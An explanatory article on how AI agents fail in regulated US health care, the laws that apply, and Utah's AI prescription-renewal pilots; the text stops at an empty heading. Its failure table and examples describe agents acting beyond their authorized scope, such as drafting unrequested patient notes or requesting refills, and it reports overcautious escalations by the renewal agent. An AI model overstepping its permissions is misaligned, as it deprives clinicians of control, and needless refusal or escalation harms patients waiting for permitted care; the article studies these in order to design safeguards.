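# How AI agents fail in regulated health care, and how product teams guard against it

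## What health care agents do and which rules apply to them

Health care agents are computer systems that carry out clinical or administrative tasks for hospitals, insurers and patients with little human direction at each step. Each is built around a large language model, a program that learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Chatbots use the same technology, but an agent's model can also call other software, such as a patient record system or a pharmacy network, to finish a task in several steps. Some health systems now use agents to sort and answer patients' messages, fill in orders for a doctor to approve, or ask insurers to cover a treatment. Mistakes in this work can injure someone or break laws on privacy, medical devices or professional licensing, most of which predate agents.

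### From answering to acting

Ask a chatbot how to move a medical appointment and it will write out instructions. An agent can move the appointment. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, a survey of how such systems work, describes an agent as a set of five parts:

A = (π, M, T, V, E)

Here π is the language model, which proposes the next action; M is the memory; T is the set of tools, meaning other software the agent can use; V is the set of verifiers, which check proposed actions; and E is the environment. In a clinic, the environment is the record, the calendar and the patient on the phone. The agent observes the environment, retrieves relevant information from its memory, and proposes an action, which a verifier checks. If the action passes, a tool carries it out, which changes both the environment and the memory, and the cycle repeats. Each request to other software is called a tool call.

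In an invented example, a patient who had knee surgery on Monday the 1st has a follow-up visit on Thursday the 11th. She texts the clinic to ask whether she can come the week after instead.

1. The agent reads the record. It makes a tool call to the electronic health record, the software that holds patients' charts and through which clinicians place orders. Back come the appointment and an instruction from the surgeon to see her within 14 days of the operation. In the following week, only Monday the 15th will do.
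2. It plans. A sensible plan secures the new slot before giving up the old one.
3. It searches. The scheduling system returns two openings on the 15th, the agent offers both, and the patient picks 10:40.
4. A guardrail runs. A guardrail is any check outside the model's own judgment that blocks, changes or redirects what the agent does. This one is a fixed rule, a few lines of ordinary code that compare the new date with the 14-day limit and give the same answer every time for the same input.
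5. The agent acts. It books 10:40, cancels Thursday and texts a confirmation, and the clinic's systems enter each change in an audit log, a time-stamped record of who or what read or changed data and on whose authority.

If the 15th had been full, the agent should have escalated the case, which means handing it to a qualified person, probably the surgeon's nurse. The model might well have kept to the 14 days without any guardrail. But it might have done so in only 98 cases out of 100, and a clinic that reschedules hundreds of visits a week would notice a 2% failure rate.

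Agents are more likely to make a mistake in longer tasks. If an agent gets each step right 98 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a ten-step task without a mistake about 82 percent of the time.

### How agents fail

The failures fall roughly into seven types, though one incident can belong to several. The examples are invented.

| Failure | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
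| Fabrication | A statement in the output that nothing in the source data supports, often called a hallucination | The confirmation text tells the patient to stop her blood thinner, which no clinician ordered. |
| Omission | A relevant fact or step that the agent leaves out | The agent moves the visit but leaves the X-ray that should come before it on the old date. |
| Acting on stale or missing data | The agent relies on a record that is out of date or incomplete | The agent books day 14 from a copy of the chart that predates the surgeon's change to ten days. |
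| Missed escalation | The agent carries on where it should have handed over to a person | The patient mentions a hot, swollen calf, and the agent offers her Monday at 10:40. |
| Acting outside the permitted scope | The agent does something nobody authorized it to do | While moving the visit, the agent also requests a refill of her painkillers. |
| Exposing data | Patient data reach someone with no right to see them | The agent texts the reason for the visit to a number that now belongs to a stranger. |
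| Error the reviewer lets through | A person checks the output and approves the mistake | A nurse approves forty changed appointments in two minutes, one of them a month too late. |

Fabrication is the best known of these. *Safety, Hallucination, and Failure Modes in Agentic Health AI* (2026), a literature review, divides it into factual errors (a wrong drug name), invented citations, numerical errors (a miscalculated dose) and contextual errors. A contextual error is a statement that is true in general but wrong for this patient, so it can be caught only by checking the patient's chart, not a textbook.

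The review also lists earlier failures, such as an agent querying the wrong database, misreading the results, or losing a patient's details during a long task. These are better thought of as causes, since any of them can lead to an omission or an action on missing data.

An agent can exceed its scope without malfunctioning. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a chapter for managers of academic medical centers, gives the example of an agent with permission to route inbox messages. The agent infers from one message that a test result needs follow-up and drafts a note to the patient that no clinician requested. The chapter treats the surprise as a safety event whether or not the action was correct, because clinicians cannot supervise an agent if they do not know what it can do.

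The last row of the table describes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. This complicates the design of safeguards because human review is the usual remedy for the problems in all the other rows. *Safety, Hallucination, and Failure Modes in Agentic Health AI* includes an index for measuring this bias. It is the difference between the rate at which clinicians accept recommendations from an AI and the rate at which they accept equivalent recommendations attributed to a human colleague, divided by the second rate. If they accept 90 percent from the AI and 75 percent from the colleague, the index is 0.2. Any value above zero indicates bias.

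An agent's accuracy makes the problem worse. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* points out that a clinician who has approved 200 sound recommendations in a row will read the next one less carefully. Hospitals should therefore be wary of a review step in which clinicians almost never overrule the agent. The agent may be excellent, or the clinicians may have stopped checking its recommendations, and a hospital cannot tell which from the override rate alone.

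### Why an action is hard to take back

A person can notice an agent's wrong answer before acting on it, but a wrong action takes effect immediately, and correcting the record later does not undo what other people did in the meantime. If an agent cancels a visit by mistake, the clinic may give the slot to another patient within minutes, and restoring the visit means displacing that patient. No one can unsend a text message. A mistaken request to an insurer stays in the insurer's system, outside the hospital's control, and a pharmacist may fill a mistaken prescription before anyone looks at the log.

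*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* treats the time between an action and its discovery as the safety variable to watch. Chains of agents can lengthen that delay. One agent might pass a mistaken recommendation to a second, which schedules a procedure, and a third might then request payment for it, each accepting its input as correct. By the time a person sees the result, the error has to be corrected in three systems.

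The practical response is to sort actions by how much damage they can do and how easily staff can reverse them. Xu suggests that an agent run read-only queries with little deliberation, and that irreversible operations such as writes and payments trigger extra verification or human confirmation. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* turns the same idea into an illustrative scheme for hospitals:

- Reading the record needs no approval for each action, provided the agent has its own identity and limited access.
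- Approval is optional for routing a message to a clinical queue and for submitting a low-risk insurance request.
- A clinician must sign off on any message to a patient that the agent drafts.
- A clinician must approve every change to the problem list or medication list, and every order, one at a time.

Prior review means approving an output before it takes effect. In retrospective review, a clinician checks the output afterward, which is cheaper but catches errors later. The chapter accepts retrospective review only when staff can easily reverse the action, there are too many cases to check each one, and a reliable mechanism flags the unusual ones. For any agent that takes actions, the chapter also asks for a way to pause it, a named person authorized to do so, a plan for doing the work by hand during the pause, and a test before deployment. This scheme is one source's proposal, and hospitals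 set these requirements differently.

### Which rules apply

Several older bodies of law, rather than a single statute, cover health care agents in the United States. Each covers part of what an agent does, and which ones apply depends on the task.

Privacy law applies to nearly every health care agent because nearly all of them read patient data. The main federal statute is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, or HIPAA. It covers protected health information, meaning health data tied to an identifiable person, and places duties on covered entities and business associates. A covered entity is a health plan, a clearinghouse that converts health data between formats, or a provider that sends health information electronically for standard transactions such as insurance claims. A business associate is an outside person or company that creates, receives, maintains or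 transmits protected health information on a covered entity's behalf.

In the knee surgery case, the clinic is a covered entity. A startup that runs the scheduling agent for the clinic is a business associate and must sign a contract that limits what it does with the data. If the startup sends charts to another company that hosts the language model, that company is normally a business associate too. If the patient downloads a health app on her own and its maker has no arrangement with the clinic, the maker is usually neither a covered entity nor a business associate, and HIPAA then does not govern what it does with the information she types.

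HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard requires both kinds of organization to make reasonable efforts to limit the protected health information they use, disclose or request to what they need for the purpose. The scheduling agent needs the appointment, the operation date and the surgeon's instruction, but not the patient's psychiatric history. The standard restricts some agents more than others because it has exceptions, the largest of which covers disclosures to a provider, or requests by a provider, for treatment. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* reports, however, that many vendors ask for broad access to the record during setup because that makes integration simpler, and it advises hospitals to negotiate how much access they grant.

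The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device when it has a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. Some clinical decision support software, which advises clinicians, is exempt. The device rules don't cover plain scheduling and billing software.

States handle most professional licensing, including who may diagnose, prescribe or practice nursing. Language models are not licensed, so a task that requires a license must be done under a licensed person's authority unless the state makes an exception.

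Insurance rules govern how, and how quickly, insurers decide what to pay for. A 2024 federal rule that bears directly on agents sets deadlines for prior authorization, the approval an insurer requires before it will cover certain treatments. Insurers subject to the rule, mainly those in public programs, have 72 hours to answer an urgent request and seven days to answer a standard one. According to *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, those deadlines are a main reason hospitals are automating their side of the process.

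Malpractice liability applies after a patient has been harmed. The patient can sue a clinician or hospital whose care fell below the accepted standard, and a clinician who approved an agent's mistake is an obvious defendant.

Different laws can apply to an agent at different points in the same conversation. Rescheduling a visit mainly raises privacy questions. But if the patient mentions a swollen calf, which could mean a blood clot, any reply about how urgent it is starts to look like triage, a task for licensed staff and possibly for a regulated device. A product team that has planned only for scheduling may have no safeguard for replies about symptoms.

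### What is in use in late 2026

Most AI used in American health care drafts and summarizes text. In a 2026 American Medical Association survey reported by HealthLeaders, 81 percent of physicians said they use AI in their practice, mainly for documentation and for summarizing research. They reported an average of 2.3 uses each, up from 1.1 three years earlier. *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 31.5 percent of 2,174 hospitals surveyed in 2024 already had generative AI (the kind that writes text) built into their electronic health record, and another 24.7 percent planned to add it within a year.

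The most common clinical product is the ambient scribe, which listens to a visit and drafts the note. By June 2025, nearly two-thirds of hospitals on Epic, a widely used record system, had adopted one, according to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026). A scribe that only drafts notes is barely an agent, since the clinician reviews and signs each note before it becomes official.

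HIT Consultant (2026) cites a survey in which 37 percent of health systems, and 48 percent of large ones, used generative AI in billing and payment work. Much of this adoption is still shallow. In a Deloitte survey cited in the same article, about 30 percent of health systems ran generative AI at scale in selected areas, and 2 percent ran it across the whole organization.

Estimates of how many health care organizations use AI agents vary widely. According to TechTarget, KLAS Research, which surveys buyers of health technology, interviewed 3,370 people at 1,742 organizations for a 2025 report. HIT Consultant (2025) reported that only 17 of them brought up agentic AI and only one organization was using it. In McKinsey's *Generative AI in healthcare*, 19 percent of respondents said their organizations had implemented agentic AI, and another 51 percent were running proofs of concept. Deloitte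 put the share at 61 percent.

Much of the gap probably comes from who answered and what counted as a yes. KLAS seems to have counted people who raised the subject themselves. McKinsey's respondents include health services and technology firms, which adopt faster than the rest. Deloitte's 61 percent combines organizations that are building agents with those that have only secured a budget. Its sample was 100 technology executives, half of them at insurers, according to Constellation Research's *Healthcare value chain eyes agentic AI efficiencies*. Vendors also use the word "agentic" loosely. The KLAS count is a year old and surely too low for late 2026, but the higher numbers do not measure the share of hospitals where software acts on patients' records unsupervised.

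*Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI* (Pennic, 2026) describes a September survey in which 88 percent of health care organizations were preparing for autonomous agents and 72 percent were using AI that nobody had approved. Imprivata sells software that controls who can log in to what, so it has an interest in the finding. But even if the true figure is only half as high, many hospitals could not list the AI that handles their data or say what it is allowed to do.

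Numbers on how much these tools may do without approval are scarcer. Clinical orders seem to be the most restricted. Richard Zane, a physician and chief innovation officer at the Colorado health system UCHealth, told the trade publication Becker's that UCHealth's AI can recommend and prebuild orders, "but a clinician must click 'accept'". Awesome Capital reposted the Becker's article as *Kill switches, guardrails* (2026). Replies to patients usually start as drafts for a clinician to review, although *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* notes that some inbox tools can send them directly. Agents have the most freedom with requests to insurers, and the chapter describes some that submit them without a clinician looking at the specific case.

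In a survey reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI*, 75 percent of health system leaders said they rely on people to validate AI output, and 12.5 percent said fully autonomous AI had given them the most value. A health technology vendor released the results. They are weak evidence because the percentages in the article are all multiples of 12.5, which is consistent with a sample of only eight people.

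### Guardrails in 49 published agents

Researchers are building far more ambitious agents than most hospitals run, and their papers give some idea of how much attention safeguards get during design. In *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026) reviewed 49 studies of health care agents from October 2023 to June 2025, chosen from an initial 137. They rated 29 features of each agent as fully implemented, partially implemented or absent.

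For a full score on safety guardrails, an agent needed several stages of protection with automated detectors, tests against deliberate attack, and a way to fix problems quickly. Three of the 49 met that standard. Another 14 had isolated filters or occasional human review without systematic testing. The remaining 32 had either no explicit safeguard or no evidence that their safeguards worked.

About 86 percent of the agents had no point in the middle of a task at which a person could approve or redirect them, and a similar share made no explicit link to any law or standard. Only about 4 percent had robust ways to recover from errors. None could fully detect and correct a decline in its own performance as patients or practices changed, an ability hospitals would need in any agent they planned to run for years.

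These numbers describe research papers. Vatsal and colleagues deliberately excluded production systems, and a commercial product may have safeguards that no paper mentions. They also scored strictly, counting a mechanism as absent if a paper claimed it without giving a concrete procedure. Human review counted as absent if it took place only after the agent had finished, which is how most hospitals check a draft. A missing guardrail on actions matters less for the roughly half of the 49 that produced only text and called no outside tools than for the ten that could fully plan a treatment or write a prescription.

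## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah

In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to test an agent that renews prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The agent belongs to Doctronic, a company that runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. A patient whose prescription has run out can ask the agent for another 30, 60 or 90 days of the same drug. Renewals normally require a licensed prescriber, so Doctronic needed the state to hold off enforcing its licensing rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can arrange this for one company and one product for up to 12 months at a time, if the agency that regulates the profession agrees.

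Doctors check every renewal at first, but the plan is to remove most of that checking in stages. The pilot's safety therefore depends on how much the early stages can reveal about the agent.

### How a renewal works

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, describes the workflow. Suppose a patient has run out of refills for lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug.

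1. Doctronic tells her that she is dealing with generative AI, how it will use and share her data, and how to complain to the state. She must acknowledge this before going further.
2. She opens a free account and proves her identity through an outside verification service. This also stops one person from collecting several refills through several accounts.
3. She photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Image recognition software reads the drug and dose and compares the name with her verified identity. If it can't read the label or match the name, she gets an email address for technical support and the process ends.
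4. The agent queries Surescripts, a national network that carries prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it escalates the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.
5. The agent takes a history in eight parts. It confirms the exact drug, dose, frequency and route, and the condition the drug treats. It asks whether the drug is working and whether she has side effects, and checks for interactions with everything else she takes. It then covers recent changes in her health (including whether she has had the lab tests she is due), her allergies, and any symptoms related to the drug or the condition.
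6. The agent compares all this with clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or escalates it to a doctor.
7. An approved renewal goes to the pharmacy she chose, with a notice that an AI system produced it. The pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

The patient can ask for a human doctor at any point. The agent must escalate on its own when information conflicts, when the patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug, or when the case is too complex. The agreement refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" for complexity but does not specify them.

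Some of these checks are much more reliable than others. A fixed rule can compare the dose on a label with the dose in Surescripts, but deciding whether a patient's new cough is a side effect of lisinopril takes judgment. If the model misses the connection, it will probably also fail to escalate. Doctronic's proposal adds a second language model that reviews every conversation, automated alerts for dangerous interactions, and a log of every decision point. The agreement does not require Doctronic to report how often the second model catches the first one's mistakes.

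### Fixed limits and monthly reports

The agent may renew only drugs on a fixed list, or formulary. The signed version has 192 entries. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has since removed butalbital, a barbiturate used for headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The agent may not renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a dose. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video.

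The list excludes injectable drugs, as well as warfarin, lithium and methotrexate, which require regular blood tests. But it includes some drugs that leave room for mistakes, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause serious bleeding, and the steroid prednisone.

Each month Doctronic must tell the state how many requests the agent accepted and denied, how many of each a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor agreed, with separate agreement rates for acceptances and denials. Separate rates are sensible because wrongly approving a blood thinner is a very different mistake from wrongly refusing an allergy pill. The reports also cover complaints and include redacted excerpts from a random sample of cases.

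Doctronic must report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". This is a weak way to find injuries, because a patient who starts bleeding on a renewed blood thinner will probably go to an emergency room, and the agreement does not require the hospital to tell Doctronic.

### The three phases of review

Under the signed agreement, the first phase covers 250 patients, and a Utah-licensed doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors still review every decision, but after the prescription has gone out. In the third phase, they review a sample of 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, analyze the escalated cases every quarter, and do a broader review once a year.

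Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check of 10 percent of cases, but the agreement requires review of every case in that phase.

The state later changed the rule for leaving phase one. According to the office's FAQ, each medication group now advances separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. The FAQ does not define the groups, but the formulary lists drugs in nine classes, such as cardiovascular, mental health and eye drugs. If those are the groups, Doctronic must fill at least 2,250 prescriptions, rather than 250, to move the whole formulary out of phase one.

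The new rule improves on the old one, under which a long run of routine statin renewals could have released blood thinners from prior review after a doctor had checked only a few blood thinner renewals. One drawback is that the new rule counts prescriptions, whereas the agreement counted patients. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many people return almost immediately for a second or third prescription. Three renewals for one patient who knows her medical history well are a weaker test than renewals for three different patients.

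A doctor's name appears on every prescription in all three phases, but from phase two onward, the patient may take the drug before that doctor has looked at the case.

### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results for the pilot's first five months, when every case still went to a doctor. The agent recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reasons for escalating included complications and the need for new lab work.

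When the agent recommended renewal, the first doctor agreed 91 percent of the time. In the remaining 9 percent, the doctor wanted more information, such as lab results, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of cases. Doctors judged 31 percent of the escalations overcautious.

For every 1,000 requests, those percentages work out as follows:

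| Agent's decision | Doctors' judgment | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| Escalate | Escalation was appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Escalation was overcautious | 87 |

The figure of 1,000 is only for illustration. Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the actual number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has started an independent review.

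The 91 percent figure is a better number to use than the 97 percent figure. Second doctors saw only the cases in which the first doctor had hesitated, so their review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If they had also reviewed the 91 percent that the first doctor approved, they would probably have questioned some of those.

Whether 91 percent is good depends on how often two doctors agree on the same renewal. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with one another. This is plausible because the second doctor sided with the agent in about two-thirds of the disputed cases. It is also a modest standard, because doctors can disagree with the agent no more often than with one another, but on more dangerous cases.

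About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on a public status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that Doctronic had rated its disagreements as posing no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. An outside security test found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate attack, but the office concluded that the guardrails substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

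Before these results came out, the state had cited a much higher figure. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that the Department of Commerce said Doctronic's recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99 percent of cases. The number probably comes from a study described in Doctronic's proposal, in which the company's AI and human clinicians handled 500 urgent-care video visits. Their treatment plans aligned in 99.2 percent of cases and their leading diagnoses in 81 percent. Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study, and it tested urgent care rather than decisions about whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months.

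The overcautious escalations make it tempting to let the agent approve more requests. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to do this. In comments quoted by TechTarget, the state's AI office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it would not rush to reduce it.

Tuning the agent to escalate less would help patients who now wait for a doctor unnecessarily, but results from the earlier version may not apply to the tuned one. The agreement provides for regular updates and doesn't require an updated agent to return to phase one. TechTarget cites a related worry from Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, that vendors can significantly change a tool after its adoption with less scrutiny than it first received.

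### What 250 correct renewals can show

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. That sounds reassuring, but an agent with a fairly high error rate could get through 250 cases by luck. If each renewal independently has a probability p of being seriously wrong, the chance of seeing no serious errors in n renewals is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest error rate still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record 5 percent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 250 renewals, that is 3/250, or 1.2 percent. An agent with that error rate would make about 12 serious mistakes a month if it handled 1,000 renewals a month.

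If the next 1,000 renewals are also free of serious errors, the upper bound falls to 3/1,250, or 0.24 percent. But the agent acts on those renewals before a doctor reviews them, so any error reaches the pharmacy first.

The same calculation shows why the change to medication groups matters. If only 10 of the first 250 renewals had been for blood thinners, finding no serious errors in those 10 would be consistent with a serious error rate as high as 26 percent for that group. With 250 renewals in the group, the upper bound is 1.2 percent.

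Sampled review in phase three is much weaker at finding rare errors. If 1 renewal in 1,000 is seriously wrong, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains at least one such error is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 percent

Suppose Doctronic processes 1,000 renewals a month, of which one on average is seriously wrong, and doctors review 10 percent of them. The doctors would see a seriously wrong renewal about once every ten months. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, they would need to review about 3,000 renewals, which would take two and a half years. In that time, about 30 patients would receive a seriously wrong prescription. If doctors reviewed only 5 percent of renewals, the low end of the range, it would take five years.

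These estimates assume that doctors recognize every serious error they see, which is optimistic given automation bias. If they recognize only half, the waiting times double.

After phase two, the pilot still has safeguards besides sampling, since pharmacists and patients can raise concerns and the second language model reviews every conversation. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how often ordinary renewals are seriously wrong. If busy clinics make more than 1 serious error per 1,000 renewals, an agent that makes 1 per 1,000 would be an improvement. A small random sample could not show that improvement, so Utah would need either much larger samples or data on what happened to the patients afterward.

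### The medical board's call for suspension

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the immediate suspension of the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that renewals are not routine, because each one requires a fresh look at the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that assessment, it said, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override its duty to have medical professionals review such programs in advance.

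The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the state had no financial interest in the outcome. They said a doctor approved every renewal in phase one, so the program already met the standard of care. They also said the board is advisory and argued that it should have acted in a public meeting rather than by letter.

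The reply is a reasonable defense of phase one. It is less convincing as an answer to the board, whose objection applies mostly to the later phases, when patients may start taking a renewed drug before any doctor has looked at the case. The state said Doctronic must show consistent safety before those phases begin. But the agreement lists the agreement rate among its benchmarks without specifying what rate would count as safe.

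The dispute stems from different views of what a renewal is. Doctronic's proposal calls renewals "repetitive administrative tasks", while the board sees each one as a clinical decision. Doctronic's own eight-part history supports the board's view, because it includes questions about side effects and lab tests, which an administrative task would not require. Yet many clinics approve renewals from a queue without asking those questions, so the board is comparing the agent with careful practice that patients do not always get.

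Relations have since improved. The board set up a working group on AI that meets regularly with the office and reviews new proposals. There were about 40 proposals at the time of the state's slides. Outside pressure continued in June, when the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote to the board with concerns about the pilot and urged it to push for strong safeguards and ongoing physician oversight.

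### Renewing without the patient's full record

Suppose that a month ago the lisinopril patient's own doctor found that her potassium was too high and told her to stop taking the drug, but nobody canceled the prescription. The name on the bottle matches her identity, and Surescripts shows no newer prescription. The agent would learn of the problem only if she mentioned it when asked about recent changes in her health. If she misunderstood her doctor or forgot, the agent may well renew a drug that could harm her.

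Her electronic health record would show both the test result and the instruction, but the original agreement does not require Doctronic's agent to have access to that record. Prior review only partly solves the problem, because the reviewing doctor works from the information the agent gathered. Doctors sometimes noticed missing information, as their requests for lab results show, but they are less likely to notice it when the patient's account seems complete.

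The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 6, 2026) describes a health record as "a clinical narrative" and Surescripts as "a fill record". According to the memorandum, the health record may contain lab results, a pregnancy, or a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which matters for a patient taking certain antidepressants.

The office nevertheless argued against making access to the record a strict requirement. Its main reason was that other prescribers often work without one:

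- Emergency and urgent care doctors may rely on Surescripts or on what the patient tells them.
- Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose earlier records they usually can't see.
- Doctors covering for a colleague may approve renewals from a queue without looking closely at recent tests.
- Pharmacists in most states can give an emergency refill from the dispensing history alone. In Utah this covers 30 days or the quantity last dispensed.

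The office acknowledged the weakness in this comparison. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know her, but an agent conversing with her by text has neither advantage. A full record is also most useful for long-term conditions, which the pilot targets. The memo does not discuss another difference. An emergency refill is a stopgap until the patient can reach her doctor, while the agent can renew a drug for 90 days.

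The memo describes three options. Option A would allow a renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's record or the patient agreed to a free video visit with a Doctronic clinician. Under option B, Doctronic would recommend these steps on the first or second visit, and patients who declined would give a reason. Option C would change nothing. The office recommended option B.

Two of the office's arguments for option B over option A are open to doubt. The first is about access. The office cites an estimate that 22.1 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and worries that a strict rule would shut many of them out. But under option A, those patients could have a free video visit instead, so the rule would exclude only people who also refused the visit, and that group may be much smaller.

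The second argument is that the formulary already excludes the drugs for which the record matters most, including those that require routine lab monitoring. The memo's own examples do not fit this argument well. It cites kidney tests as relevant to metformin and thyroid tests as part of what a record adds, but the formulary includes both metformin and the thyroid hormone levothyroxine.

The office also proposed stricter rules for the riskier drugs that remained:

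- For apixaban, rivaroxaban and the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, the agent would ask about bleeding, neurological symptoms, new interacting drugs and upcoming procedures before each renewal. Any "yes" would go to a doctor. Current lab results would have to be on file, and the patient would see a doctor at about day 90, with further reviews twice a year.
- The agent could not renew short, tapering courses of steroids on its own. Patients on long-term prednisone would see a doctor at day 60 and then every quarter.
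- Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at day 90.

These rules address the missing-record problem more directly than option B. They list the facts that make a drug dangerous and require evidence of some of them, instead of relying on the patient's memory. But for lisinopril, the patient in the example would get only the recommendation in option B, which she could decline.

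According to the state's slides, changes to the pilot include better record access and clearer procedures for certain drugs. The memo also included a request that Doctronic remove a malpractice disclaimer from its terms of service.

### Legion Health and Nolla Health

Utah has approved other prescribing agents under rather different conditions. Legion Health's agent renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. Fact sheets from the Utah Department of Commerce list its exclusions, which include antipsychotics and controlled substances such as benzodiazepines. The agent must immediately hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, which the state calls hard stops. The rule is fixed, but applying it still depends on the model recognizing signs such as suicidal thoughts in what a patient writes.

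Under an agreement announced in October 2026, Nolla Health's agent goes beyond renewals by diagnosing mild acne and issuing first prescriptions. It can prescribe only approved creams and gels, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It must block or escalate any patient who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. The office's FAQ sets out its stages of review.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
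|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renews about 190 drugs | Renews psychiatric drugs | Diagnoses acne and prescribes topical drugs |
| Prior review | One doctor, for 250 prescriptions in each medication group | One doctor, for 250 requests | Two independent doctors |
| Required to advance | The office's approval; no agreement rate in the signed contract | Above 98% agreement | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |
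| Retrospective review | Every decision for 1,000 patients | 1,000 requests, with above 99% agreement | Weekly |
| Sampled review | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |

The FAQ puts the number of cases Nolla needs to advance only at "hundreds".

Doctronic's early agreement rate of 91 percent, or 97 percent by a more generous count, would not have met Legion's 98 percent standard. The comparison is rough, since Legion handles a narrower set of drugs and may count a doctor's request for more information differently. Still, it shows that the choice of threshold matters, and Doctronic's signed agreement doesn't set one.

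Legion's thresholds are less strict than they look because 250 cases is a small sample. The agent scores above 98 percent only if doctors disagree with it in four cases or fewer. An agent that doctors disagree with 3.6 percent of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of passing.

Nolla's requirement of no missed hard stops is well chosen because it separates dangerous failures from ordinary differences of opinion. The strength of the evidence from passing it depends on how many patients should have triggered a hard stop. If only 20 of several hundred should have, catching all 20 would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to 14 percent. The state could get a better estimate by testing the agent on many simulated patients who are pregnant or underage.

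Nolla's pilot also has stricter rules for responding to failures. The company must report a severe adverse event, data breach or critical system failure to the state within 24 hours, which immediately pauses the agent's independent prescribing and restores human review of every case. Doctronic's original agreement does not automatically restore full review, although the state can end the pilot at any time.

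### The October 2026 expansion

Nolla was one of three pilots that Utah added in October 2026. Of the other two, August AI will handle prescription refills, and Expect Fitness will provide assessments and exercise plans for pelvic floor therapy. Vaidya (2026) writes in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that all three could eventually provide medication or care plans without human review.

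At the same time, the state announced that it would use outside evaluators. According to the FAQ, technical auditing firms and academic health organizations will examine decision logs with patients' identities removed, and will stress-test the guardrails to check the companies' claims. Evaluators approved by the office will also vet new proposals. The FAQ does not name the evaluators. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the office signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test tools and report back, so the two health systems may be among them.

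Doctronic's pilot was still in phase one when Fierce Healthcare reported on it, seven months into the partnership. The FAQ, updated to cover the October pilots, announces no move to phase two. According to the FAQ, Doctronic's first 12 months end in October 2026, and the office will decide whether the pilot continues. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic would like to add injectable drugs, including the GLP-1 drugs used for diabetes, once the system has proved safe. Oskowitz told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the company's AI could eventually order tests and analyze the results.

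## Agents tested on simulated patient records

Doctors in Utah found the renewal agent's mistakes by reviewing requests from real patients. A product team can find many mistakes earlier by running its agent on a copy of a record system, where a wrong order never reaches a pharmacy. Researchers have published several such tests since 2025. The best agents complete nearly all the short tasks but fail about half of the long ones, and some changes that raise an agent's score also make it more dangerous.

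### How a test works

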